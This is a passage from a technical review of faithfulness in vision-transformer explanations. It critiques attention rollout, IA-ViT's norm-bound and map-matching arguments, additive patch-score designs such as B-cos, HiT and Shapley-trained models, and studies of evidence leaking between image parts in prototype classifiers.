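$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

where $A_L$ contains the layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. The factor of one half assumes that a token's earlier content and its attention update matter equally in every block. *Token Transformation Matters* criticises this assumption because the two can differ greatly in size and direction. Rollout also needs a class token that attends to the whole image, so Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark.

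In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that methods of this family, most of which use rollout, did not perform as well as the best existing methods for vision transformers. Multiplying small numbers over many layers can produce values close to zero. One rollout variant produced nearly blank maps for a ViT-Base model and scored worse than random, though it was competitive on a larger model. The early layers mostly added noise, and leaving out the first half of the network improved several methods.

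More recent work tries to remove the noise from the attention weights themselves. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) combines the layers separately for each head, then keeps only the values that exceed the head's average by a chosen number of standard deviations. This prevents heads with flat, uninformative maps from diluting the others. The final map is a weighted sum over the heads.

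Filtering improved ordinary rollout's deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 on photographs of Mexican buildings. On SALICON, a set of photographs with several objects each, it improved the score only from 0.324 to 0.323. A version that also uses the gradients for one class reached 0.282 on the buildings, so adding class information helped more than filtering did.

Ayyar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removing either the most or the least important patches first. The difference between the two was 0.02 for random maps, 1.26 for a fixed spot in the centre and 8.05 for the filtered maps. This is good evidence that processed attention can reflect what a model uses. AttnLRP, which traces contributions through the whole network instead of only the attention weights, did better, at 8.69. The paper also found that the filtered maps resemble where people look,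 which concerns plausibility.

These results make attention a useful but incomplete clue. They are also hard to reconcile with Mondal and Jagtap's review, which describes raw attention as an unreliable explanation of a model's decisions but presents IA-ViT's attention maps as showing what influenced that model's decisions. Both claims can be right only if IA-ViT's training makes its attention more faithful than usual, and Qiang and colleagues offer two arguments that it does.

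### The norm bound

The first argument is mathematical. The interpreter's attention layer multiplies the matrix of attention weights $A$ by the matrix of values $V$ to get its output $S = AV$. Qiang and colleagues state that $\|A\| \le 1$, where the bars denote a norm, a measure of a matrix's size, and conclude that

$$\|S\| = \|A\|\,\|V\|\cos(A,V) \le \|V\|$$

They argue that optimising $S$ pushes it towards this upper limit, which it can reach only if the attention weights align with the discriminative features in $V$. The weights would then be an "inherently explainable decomposition" of the input.

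The bound holds for the norm defined as the largest row sum of absolute values, because every row of $A$ sums to one. For that norm, it means only that an average can't be larger than the largest thing averaged. The bound doesn't generally hold for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If all 196 tokens put all their attention weight on the same token, $A$ makes 196 copies of that token's value, and its spectral norm is $\sqrt{196} = 14$.

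The spectral norm of $A$ exceeds 1 whenever some patches receive more total attention than others. The total attention a patch receives is the sum of its column in $A$. The 196 column sums average 1, so the vector of these sums has a length of at least 14, and exactly 14 only if they are all equal. Multiplying a vector of 196 ones, which has length 14, by the transpose of $A$ gives this vector of sums. If the sums are unequal, the transpose lengthens the vector of ones, so its spectral norm, which is the same as that of $A$, exceeds 1. For this norm, the bound would therefore hold only if every patch received the same total attention.

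The formula also includes a cosine, like the one for the dot product of two vectors, but $A$ has 196 columns and $V$ has 768, so there is no ordinary angle between them.

Even a correct bound wouldn't support the conclusion, because training doesn't maximise the size of $S$. Training minimises the loss, which depends on the differences between class scores, so a larger output that raises every score equally leaves the loss unchanged. If training did maximise the output in the sense where the bound holds, one token attending entirely to the token with the largest value would be enough, and the token it attends to could just as well come from the background.

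### Matching sets of maps

The second argument is that the attention loss aligns the interpreter's attention with the extractor's. But this loss, the MMD, compares two sets of maps without regard to which map belongs to which image.

The MMD can be zero even when the interpreter's maps are assigned to the wrong images. For example, in a batch of two images with two patches each, the extractor's map could be (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second, while the interpreter's maps are (0, 1) for the first and (1, 0) for the second. Both sets contain the same two maps, so the MMD is exactly zero, yet on each image the interpreter highlights the patch that the extractor ignores. Likewise, reordering the interpreter's maps in a batch of 64 images would not change the loss.

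A complete swap is unlikely, since the interpreter computes each map from that image's own tokens and the distillation loss also constrains it. A more realistic risk is that the interpreter learns the typical shape of an attention map, such as a compact region near the centre, and only roughly fits its position to the image. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that a different model could learn much of its explanation ability from targets shuffled between images. IA-ViT's better scores with the attention loss could partly come from such a general pattern.

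The obvious repair is to compare the two maps of each image directly, for example with

$$\mathcal{L}_{pair} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\alpha_{int}(x_i) - \alpha_{ext}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the batch. In the example with two images, this loss is 2 instead of 0, so training would correct the swap.

If the loss reached zero, though, the interpreter's map would be identical to the class token's attention in the extractor's last layer, averaged over the heads. That map is already available from a plain vision transformer, without an interpreter or extra training. It describes only what the last block adds to a class token that holds information from the previous eleven blocks. It also leaves out the values, weights all 12 heads equally, and is the same for every class.

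A useful interpreter would therefore have to produce better maps than the attention it learns to imitate. Qiang and colleagues don't test whether it does. Their comparison includes raw attention weights from the first block of a plain vision transformer, but the interpreter learns to imitate attention from the last block of IA-ViT.

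## Patch scores that add up to the prediction

IA-ViT's predictor never uses the interpreter's map, so showing that the map explains the prediction takes a separate argument. Other designs avoid this by making the class score a sum over parts of the image and presenting the terms as the explanation. These terms always add up to the score, but they can still be a poor account of what it depended on, because the same total can be divided in many ways.

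### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, in which each input has a fixed coefficient and the contributions add up without interacting. They then let the coefficients depend on the input and replaced the raw pixels with a few learned concepts:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

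Here $h_i(x)$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is how much it counts towards the class for this input. Two neural networks compute them. The explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that this form alone guarantees nothing. Without further constraints, they write, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. A short construction proves them right. Use the pixels themselves as concepts, take any classifier $f$, and set

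$$\theta_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The terms $\theta_i(x)\,x_i$ then add up to $f(x)$ exactly. But each pixel's share of the score is proportional to its squared brightness, so every classifier gets the same map for the same photograph.

To rule out such coefficients, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require the model to behave like a linear one in the neighbourhood of each input. They add a penalty

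$$\left\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)\right\|$$

where $\nabla_x f(x)$ is how the output changes with each pixel and $J_h(x)$ is how the concepts do. If the coefficients were constants, the two terms would be equal. The brightness coefficients would usually give a large penalty, because they have nothing to do with how $f$ changes. The constraint cost little on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting.

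They also tested faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to zero and recording the drop in class probability. This avoids showing the model unfamiliar images, but a model that sums its terms passes easily. Removing a term necessarily lowers the class score by that term's value, whether or not the concept corresponds to anything in the picture.

That correspondence was fragile. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, changed the pixels of a handwritten 9, each by at most 0.3, until its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the explanation added up to the score both before and after the attack. The penalty had kept the coefficients stable, but nothing constrained how the network turned pixels into concepts.

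### B-cos transformers

With pixels as the terms of the sum, there are no concepts to translate back. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, note that many ordinary networks already have an exact linear summary for each image, apart from constant terms. These summaries are accurate, but people can't make much sense of them, and they tend to do badly on quantitative tests of explanations. So Böhle and colleagues changed the network. They replaced each linear unit, which multiplies an input $x$ by a weight vector $w$, with

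$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top}x \;\left|\cos(x,\hat{w})\right|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a constant greater than 1. The cosine is 1 if the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the input (3, 4) and the weights (1, 0), a linear unit gives 3. The cosine is 0.6, so with $B = 2$ the new unit gives 1.8. The output can never exceed the length of the input, here 5, and reaches it only if the weights line up with the input.

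This resembles the norm bound that Qiang and colleagues offer for IA-ViT, but here the bound holds, because each weight vector has length 1. Böhle and colleagues also train with a loss computed separately for each class, so raising the correct class's score lowers the loss even if other scores rise too. This encourages the weights to align with patterns typical of the class.

For a given image, each B-cos layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix that depends on the layer's input. So does an attention layer, which multiplies the values by weights computed from the tokens. Multiplying all the matrices together gives

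$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

and each pixel's contribution is its value times its entry in the row of $W(x)$ for the class. The contributions cover the whole network, including the values and the layers between attention steps that attention rollout omits. There are no constant terms left over.

The patch scores still don't show how the output would change if part of the image were missing, because $W(x)$ changes with the image. For example, a unit with two equal weights, two inputs of 1, and $B = 2$ outputs 1.41, and each input contributes 0.71. Removing one input also makes the remaining input vector less aligned with the weights, so the output drops by 0.91, to 0.50.

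### A class token that comes apart

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a sum over patches by removing connections from a standard vision transformer. In their Hindered Transformer, or HiT, the patch tokens never attend to each other. A small network updates each one separately in every block, and only the class token gathers information from them. The class token in turn skips the small network, whose nonlinear step would blend the patches together. For a single attention head, and leaving out constants, the final class token is

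$$x_L^{cls} = x_0^{cls} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\sum_{i} a_{l,i}\,u_l(x_{l,i})$$

where $a_{l,i}$ is the attention weight of patch $i$ in block $l$, and $u_l(x_{l,i})$ is its value after the block's output matrix. A linear head applied to each term gives each patch's contribution to each class, block by block. Unlike a map of attention weights, this includes the values and the head, and it differs between classes.

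The patches' contributions partly depend on one another. The attention weights in a block sum to one, so a large weight on a patch of water leaves less weight for the hull. This shrinks the hull's contribution even though the hull's token stays the same.

One strength of Jeanneret and colleagues' test is that they ran Grad-CAM and an adapted attention rollout on the same HiT that produced their own maps. On ImageNet with black patches, HiT's maps had an insertion score of 0.57 and a deletion score of 0.12, compared with 0.49 and 0.15 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 and 0.21 for rollout. Across six datasets, with black or blurred patches and both scores, HiT's maps scored better in 46 of 48 comparisons and tied in one. They scored worse only against rollout, on insertion for bird photographs with black patches. Rollout's two scores there are identical to its scores with blurred patches, so they may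 be a copying error. The comparison included only two other methods and no random maps.

HiT's maps also changed substantially when Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the classification head, with correlations with the original maps below 0.5. The same randomisation could not affect IA-ViT's maps.

This design makes HiT less accurate. The base-sized HiT classified 71.5% of ImageNet images correctly, or 75.0% when it averaged neighbouring tokens in groups of four between some blocks. DeiT-B, a standard vision transformer of the same depth, reached 81.1%. In a smaller HiT, replacing the averaging with a convolution over neighbouring tokens raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but it also mixed information from different patches again. Sharing information between patches evidently accounts for much of a vision transformer's accuracy.

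### An exact sum is easy to get

None of this machinery is necessary if the only aim is a map that adds up. Take an ordinary vision transformer, discard the class token, add the 196 final patch tokens $z_i$, and apply a linear head with weights $w_c$ for class $c$. Then

$$s_c = w_c \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{196} z_i = \sum_{i=1}^{196} w_c \cdot z_i$$

and the terms on the right are patch scores that sum exactly to the class score. The equation holds for any tokens. If the attention layers moved all the evidence into the token of the top left patch, the map would show one bright corner for every photograph, and it would still add up.

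Requiring the patch scores to add up to the class score imposes only one constraint per class, so 195 of the 196 patch scores can still vary freely. Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023) make a related criticism of self-interpreting networks in general, that many lack a theoretical foundation for genuine interpretability. They address this by requiring the network to divide the score in a particular way, using Shapley values.

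### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the profit of a group among its members. For images, the members are the $n$ patches, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. Patch $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

which is what the patch adds to the output, averaged over all orders of adding the patches. The values sum to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for an empty one. A patch that never changes the output gets zero, and two patches that always have the same effect get equal shares. The brightness map fails the second of these conditions for any classifier that ignores a bright patch.

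Suppose a class score is 1 if patches A and B are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Adding A leaves the score unchanged if A is added before B, and raises it by 1 if A is added after B. A's Shapley value is the average over these two orders, 0.5, and B's is the same. But removing either patch from the full image lowers the score by 1.

| How the model uses A and B | Score with A only | Score with B only | Score with both | Shapley values of A and B | Cost of removing A |
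|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Adds them up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The first three models have the same Shapley map, although they would react differently to a covered patch. A patch's Shapley value equals how much the prediction drops when that patch is removed only if the model adds up its patches. Shapley values do distinguish the fourth model, which is the predictor from the scanner example that uses only one of the two marked patches. If the scores only had to add up to the prediction, all the credit could have gone to B.

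### ViT-Shapley and its surrogate

Computing Shapley values exactly for 196 patches would take $2^{196}$ runs of the model. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that even KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, needs more than 100,000 masked copies of an image to converge for a vision transformer. Yoshikawa and colleagues used 500, which helps explain why their two SHAP runs agreed so poorly.

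Covert and colleagues instead trained a second vision transformer, ViT-Shapley, to output the values in one pass. It needs no correct Shapley values to learn from. For an image with a random set $S$ of visible patches, its loss is

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

with the condition that all the $\phi_i$ together equal the difference between the full and the empty image. If the sets come from a suitable distribution, which favours very small and very large ones, the exact Shapley values give the lowest possible average loss. Covert and colleagues also prove that the average error for 196 patches is at most about $\sqrt{11.7\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that the exact values leave.

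That remainder is often not zero. For the model that needs both patches, the exact values predict 0.5 for each patch alone, but the model outputs 0. The squared error is 0.25, and no explainer can reduce it without breaking the condition on the total. The error comes from the interaction between the patches, which separate scores can't represent.

ViT-Shapley explains a finished classifier, and most classifiers were never trained on images with missing patches. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy, the surrogate, to reproduce the original's full-image prediction from whatever patches remain. The ideal surrogate outputs the original's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches. This can move credit to the wrong patch. In the scanner example, an image with the mark in B always has the mark in A too, so the surrogate predicts the disease from B alone. It behaves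 like the model for which either patch is enough, and the explanation gives A and B equal credit for a prediction that depended only on A.

### Training the classifier on the Shapley loss

A classifier that computes its own Shapley values needs no surrogate. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) proved that a shallow network built from special modules can compute them exactly, though deep versions keep only some of the properties of Shapley values. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to estimate the values and predict with their sum, mostly on tabular data and small classification tasks.

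*Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2025) applies the idea to a pretrained ViT-B. The method removes the class token and uses a head to turn each of the 196 patch tokens into one score per class. The class score is the sum of the patch scores, and the model learns from the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. This part of the method gives the same exact sum as any linear head.

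During training, the same network also processes a masked copy of each image, with the hidden patches left out entirely. The Shapley loss is the squared difference between two totals for a randomly chosen class:

$$\ell_{shap} = \Big(\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x_S) - \sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

The first is the class score of the masked image $x_S$, and the second is what the same patches contributed when the whole image $x$ was visible. For example, if the hull's patches contribute 4 of the 10 points for "boat", the network should give "boat" 4 points when given only the hull. The full objective is the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this loss. At test time, the model needs only the pass over the full image.

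The patch scores here add up to the prediction by construction, and an empty image scores zero, so Covert and colleagues' bound applies. It guarantees that when the Shapley loss is near zero, the patch scores are close to the model's true Shapley values.

But a loss of zero would require much more than correct Shapley values. If the loss were zero for every set of patches, including sets of one, each patch's score in the full image would have to equal the network's score for that patch alone. That score can depend only on the patch and its position, so the model would have to score every patch independently and add up the results. Single patches aren't rare under the distribution that Fan and colleagues use. About 8.6% of masks leave one patch, and another 8.6% remove just one.

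Fan and colleagues' loss therefore pushes the classifier towards treating patches independently. Because the loss acts on the classifier's own weights, training can eliminate the 0.25 in the example by turning a model that needs both patches into one that adds up their contributions. ViT-Shapley can't do this because its classifier is already trained, so the 0.25 remains.

The strength of the push depends partly on whether gradients flow through both totals. Both come from the same weights, and the published formula marks neither as fixed. If gradients flow through both, training can move the masked score and the full-image scores towards each other. Fixing the masked score as a target would weaken the push but not remove it. In the model that needs both patches, each patch alone scores 0, so the loss would pull both patch scores in the full image to 0, and the class score with them, opposed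 only by the classification loss.

A model that adds up its patch scores is easier to explain, and its map shows how much removing a patch would change the prediction. But it may do worse on tasks where the combination of patches matters, such as telling apart two diseases that share their individual signs. $\lambda$ determines how much of the ability to use such combinations the model gives up. If the model keeps much of it, the Shapley loss stays above zero, and we can't tell from a loss of, say, 0.2 whether the patch scores are inaccurate or the patches interact.

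### Results on ImageNet

Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and three faithfulness scores on ImageNet. Higher AOPC and SaCo scores are better. TokenTM is the post hoc method from *Token Transformation Matters*, and HarsanyiNet is a convolutional network designed to compute Shapley values in one pass.

| Model | Source of the map | Accuracy (%) | AOPC | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-B | Attention rollout | 75.0 | 0.671 | 0.289 |
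| Plain ViT-B | ViT-Shapley | 75.0 | 0.676 | 0.410 |
| Plain ViT-B | TokenTM | 75.0 | 0.755 | 0.483 |
| B-cos ViT-B | Built in | 74.4 | 0.714 | 0.433 |
| BagNet | Built in | 63.5 | 0.794 | 0.512 |
| HarsanyiNet | Built in | 67.1 | 0.798 | 0.515 |
| Fan and colleagues' ViT-B | Built in | 76.8 | 0.803 | 0.520 |

The accuracy is impressive for a self-explaining model, though the gain over the plain ViT-B probably shouldn't count for much. Fan and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet and trained them further, and the plain ViT-B's 75.0% is low compared with the 81.1% that Jeanneret and colleagues list for DeiT-B. A version of CLIP whose image-text similarity is a sum over patches gives better evidence that the Shapley loss does little harm. It retrieved the right image first for 42.1% of COCO captions, compared with 42.2% for the original CLIP.

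Fan and colleagues' model has the best faithfulness scores in the table, but the scores compare maps on different models. The B-cos transformer also shows that an exact sum doesn't ensure a good score, since TokenTM does better on a plain ViT-B without one. BagNet is a more informative comparison. It is a convolutional network that scores small pieces of the image separately and adds up the results. It is trained without a Shapley loss or masked images, yet it comes within 0.01 of Fan and colleagues' model on both measures. Scoring patches independently therefore seems to be enough to get most of the advantage.

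That makes sense because the Shapley loss trains the model so that removing a group of patches lowers the prediction by exactly that group's score, a pattern that SaCo scores highly. The training therefore brings the model closer to one whose own map passes the test.

Masked images may also help because Fan and colleagues' model, unlike a plain ViT-B, was trained on them throughout fine-tuning. This could make its drops in confidence more orderly and raise its SaCo for any sensible map. It could also lower its AOPC, if the model learns to stay confident when less of the image is visible.

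The table can't separate these effects. One control would be to fine-tune a ViT-B on masked images with only the ordinary classification loss and explain it with TokenTM. If its scores rose from 0.755 and 0.483 to about 0.80 and 0.52, the masked images would account for the lead. Running RISE or Grad-CAM on Fan and colleagues' model would show whether its patch scores beat other maps of the same classifier.

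### One For All

In 2025, Naouar, Vogt and colleagues, in *One For All*, trained a similar classifier for medical images. It grew out of an earlier method from the same group, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *SALVAGE*, which trained a separate explainer for a finished classifier. The new model gives each patch two scores per class, $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it isn't. For any set of visible patches, the probabilities come from

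$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^+ + \sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^-\Big)$$

Hiding a patch replaces the first score with the second, so the patch's contribution is $\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$. The model classifies the full image with the sum of these differences. This doesn't quite match the formula above, which gives only the sum of the $\phi_i^+$ for a full image. The two agree only if the $\phi_i^-$ have the same total for every class, and no term in the training loss enforces that directly.

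The first loss trains the model to classify full images. The second trains it to find the correct label from a masked image, because Naouar and colleagues argue that removing patches is informative only if the model copes well without the irrelevant ones. The third has the same role as Fan and colleagues' Shapley loss. It compares the probabilities computed from the full image's patch scores with those computed from the masked image's, using 32 masks per image. Naouar and colleagues say they want a patch's contribution to stay the same when other patches disappear, so this loss also pushes the contributions towards independence.

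The second loss encourages the model to use redundant evidence, which can be compatible with adding up the patches because the sum is over scores before they become probabilities. With two classes, if each mark in the scanner example adds 3 points to the score, one mark gives a probability of 95% and two give 99.8%. The model therefore adds up the marks but can still recognise the disease from either one. A map that gives the marks equal shares correctly shows how the score is made up, but covering one mark would barely change the probability.

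One For All's additional training losses barely affected its accuracy. Naouar and colleagues trained the same architecture on classification alone, and it averaged 88.6% over nine datasets, against 88.5% for One For All. This comparison is cleaner than the one with a plain ViT-B because only the losses differ.

They scored the explanations with a measure that works like the gap between insertion and deletion. On images of blood cells, One For All scored 65.4, gradients 36.5 and the last block's attention −7.4. The lead over gradients was much smaller on some datasets, such as retinal photographs, where the scores were 20.3 and 18.3. Attention scored below zero on six of the nine datasets, meaning that its rankings did worse than the same rankings reversed. Gradients and attention are weak competitors, and the comparison leaves out ViT-Shapley and TokenTM.

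The classification-only model would have been a better one. Its class scores are also exact sums of patch scores, so it produces maps, but Naouar and colleagues report only its accuracy. Scoring those maps would show how much of One For All's result comes from adding up patches and how much from the two extra losses.

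## Evidence from outside the highlighted region

Self-attention mixes information between patches, so a patch's score can be an exact share of the prediction and still point to the wrong part of the image. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a ruby-throated hummingbird and its map highlights the wing. The prediction may have been based on the red throat, because attention can copy information about the throat into the wing's tokens, which the classifier then uses. Anyone who reads the map will conclude that the wing identifies the species.

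This is leakage: evidence credited to one region that came from another. It can affect any explanation based on late tokens.

### Parts that describe the whole object

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption of locality, which is that the tokens at a bird's wing, for example, mainly encode the wing. It measures how much the tokens of one part reveal about the other parts. The title refers to the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another associated with it, as "the crown" stands for a monarchy.

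Aniraj and colleagues took pretrained vision transformers and left their weights unchanged. They divided each bird or face into parts, averaged the final tokens within each part, and trained a linear classifier on each part's average to predict attributes such as a hooked bill or a blue wing. If locality holds, the head's tokens should predict the attributes of the head much better than the wing's tokens do. For a part $g$, the study defines part specificity as

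$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^+|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^-|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

where $\mathcal{K}_g^+$ contains the image regions that match the part and $\mathcal{K}_g^-$ contains all the others. The mean average precision $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well region $k$ predicts the attributes of part $g$.

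DINOv3, a large pretrained model, had a part specificity of only 0.019 on birds and 0.036 on faces, meaning that the wrong parts predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one.

That alone doesn't prove leakage, since a bird with a black head often has black wings too, so the wing's own pixels can help predict the head's colour. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each part isolated by cutting the attention between parts in every block, a form of early masking. An isolated wing can still predict the head's colour through a real correlation, but no longer through leakage. Part specificity rose to 0.070 on birds and 0.266 on faces. For the seven models tested both ways, isolation multiplied it by 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and by 4 to 15 on faces. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on birds to stronger correlations, because a bird's head and wing colours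 go together more often than wearing a hat goes with smiling.

With a model pretrained on chest X-rays, in 53% of cases on average over ten findings, the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped at least some of the area that radiologists had outlined for it. With isolated parts, the figure was 62%.

Some of the leaked evidence is useful. A model that Aniraj and colleagues trained to predict attributes only from isolated parts had a mean average precision of 63.5% on faces, compared with 72.0% for an ordinary model. On birds, it scored only 0.5 points lower. Adding the scores of an unmasked stage to those of the isolated stage gave 73.9% on faces, which they present as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability. But the combined score includes leaked evidence again, so the isolated parts explain only some of the score.

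They also argue that even slight leakage is harmful. When they weakened the links between parts instead of cutting them, the overlap on X-rays fell to 28%, compared with 58% for a model with no isolated stage and 76% for their best isolated version. I am not convinced that leakage explains the difference. A simpler isolated version, which also leaks nothing, reached only 56%, so the way the model learned its parts evidently mattered a lot.

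The study's main limit is that its linear classifiers show which information the tokens contain, but not which of it a finished classifier uses. A finished classifier could ignore information that leaked into the wing's tokens from elsewhere in the image and use only what came from the wing itself.

### Part- and prototype-based classifiers

The classifiers most exposed to this problem are those that explain a decision through parts of the object. Prototype-based classifiers compare the image with patches remembered from training and explain the result in the form "this looks like that". *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) gives their general form. The activation of prototype $p_j$ is its best match anywhere in the image, and a linear layer turns the activations into class scores:

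$$a_j = \max_l \,\mathrm{sim}(z_l, p_j), \qquad s_c = \sum_j W_{cj}\,a_j$$

where $z_l$ is the token at location $l$ and $W_{cj}$ is how much prototype $j$ counts towards class $c$. The explanation shows the best-matching location next to the training patch that the prototype came from.

The original model of this kind, ProtoPNet, used a convolutional network. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to transformers in a model called ProtoViT. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four pieces that match neighbouring patches. Before comparing patches with prototypes, the model subtracts the class token from every patch token. The subtraction is meant to sharpen the visualisations, and accuracy drops substantially without it. But the class token summarises the whole image, so every comparison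 uses information from the whole image by design.

Part-based classifiers learn a small set of parts that should cover the same regions in every image, such as a bird's head, wings and tail. PDiscoFormer, which Aniraj and several of the same colleagues built earlier, assigns each patch token to parts by comparing it with one learned vector per part. It then averages each part's tokens and classifies the image from those averages. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that maps used directly in the prediction, as PDiscoFormer's part assignments are, could guarantee faithfulness. That guarantee would have to cover the tokens as well as the maps that select them.

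Researchers had already noticed that the evidence for a prototype can come from outside the location where it matches. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) drew a box around the area where the strongest prototype matched, then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match. If all the evidence came from inside the box, changing pixels outside it would not affect the match.

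Ma and colleagues ran this test on ProtoViT, and the activation fell by 2.9%, compared with 23.7% for ProtoPNet on a convolutional network. They concluded that ProtoViT is at least as robust as convolutional models, though not immune. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports a larger relative difference for another prototype model, with a change of 0.07 on a transformer and 6.80 on a convolutional network.

Transformers probably appear to have the more local evidence only because the test makes slight changes to the outside pixels. They mix information over the whole image from the first block, so it would be strange if their evidence really were more local. If every region of the image contributes a little to a token, slight changes won't remove much of the evidence, and the match stays strong.

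### The isolation audit

A more drastic test removes the rest of the image. In the preprint *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) call an explanation region-faithful if nothing outside a region is used to compute that region's evidence. To test this, they pass each explained region's patch tokens through every block alongside only the class token and a few other auxiliary tokens, with no other patch tokens. The classifier then combines the regions as usual. If its evidence came from the regions, it should still recognise the bird.

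The audit covered six classifiers. The table shows their accuracy on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, where random guessing would give 0.5%. SOP, short for "sum of parts", selects groups of patches for each image and already encodes them separately.

| Accuracy on CUB (%) | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, on a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
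| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Model by Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

The results in the middle column aren't reliable on their own, because the models were never trained on isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues correctly controlled for this by retraining the last blocks and the classification head of each model on isolated regions.

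For PDiscoFormer, retraining recovered 29.2 of the 32.9 lost points, so most of the collapse doesn't show that a bird's parts contain too little information to identify it. The original model may have relied on leaked evidence that it could have done without, or it may have performed badly on the unfamiliar input, and we can't tell which from the accuracies. Only the remaining 3.7 points are evidence that the design needs information from outside its parts.

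ProtoViT recovered much less, but isolation also disturbs it more than the other models. When only a handful of patches remain, the class token summarises only those patches, so subtracting it removes something quite different from what it removed in training. The size of the regions matters too. Tomczyk and colleagues report that ProtoViT reached 44.8% when given the larger parts from their own model, which they take as evidence that the collapse isn't an artefact of their protocol. The result also shows that the choice of region accounts for a large share of the collapse, although 44.8% is still far below 82.5%.

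The retrained figures also have problems. Retraining didn't change the early blocks, so they still processed input they had not been adapted to. The three prototype models, which recovered least, all used a small transformer with about 12 million parameters, while the other three used the larger ViT-B, so either the design or the smaller network could explain the weaker recovery. Training also seems to have gone badly in some cases. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer had an accuracy of 50.6% with the whole image and 84.7% after isolation and retraining. Removing information can't add 34 points, so the original version must have been poorly trained for that task.

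The lost accuracy may also come from legitimate clues that span several parts of the image. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation*, found that transformers tend to consider several parts of an image jointly. For example, a classifier might use the length of a bird's beak relative to its head, which it can't judge from the beak alone. Relying on this clue is reasonable, but an explanation that highlights only the beak still wrongly attributes the clue to that part.

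### What remains when a part is gone

The second half of the audit leaves the model and its token sequence alone and changes the pixels. Let $E_n$ be the evidence that the model reports for region $n$ of the full image, $E_n^{\mathrm{alone}}$ the evidence it reports when only that region is left, and $E_n^{\mathrm{gone}}$ the evidence it reports when only that region is missing. Tomczyk and colleagues define cross-part conflation and retained evidence as

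$$\mathrm{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n^{\mathrm{alone}} - E_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \mathrm{retained} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n^{\mathrm{gone}}|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

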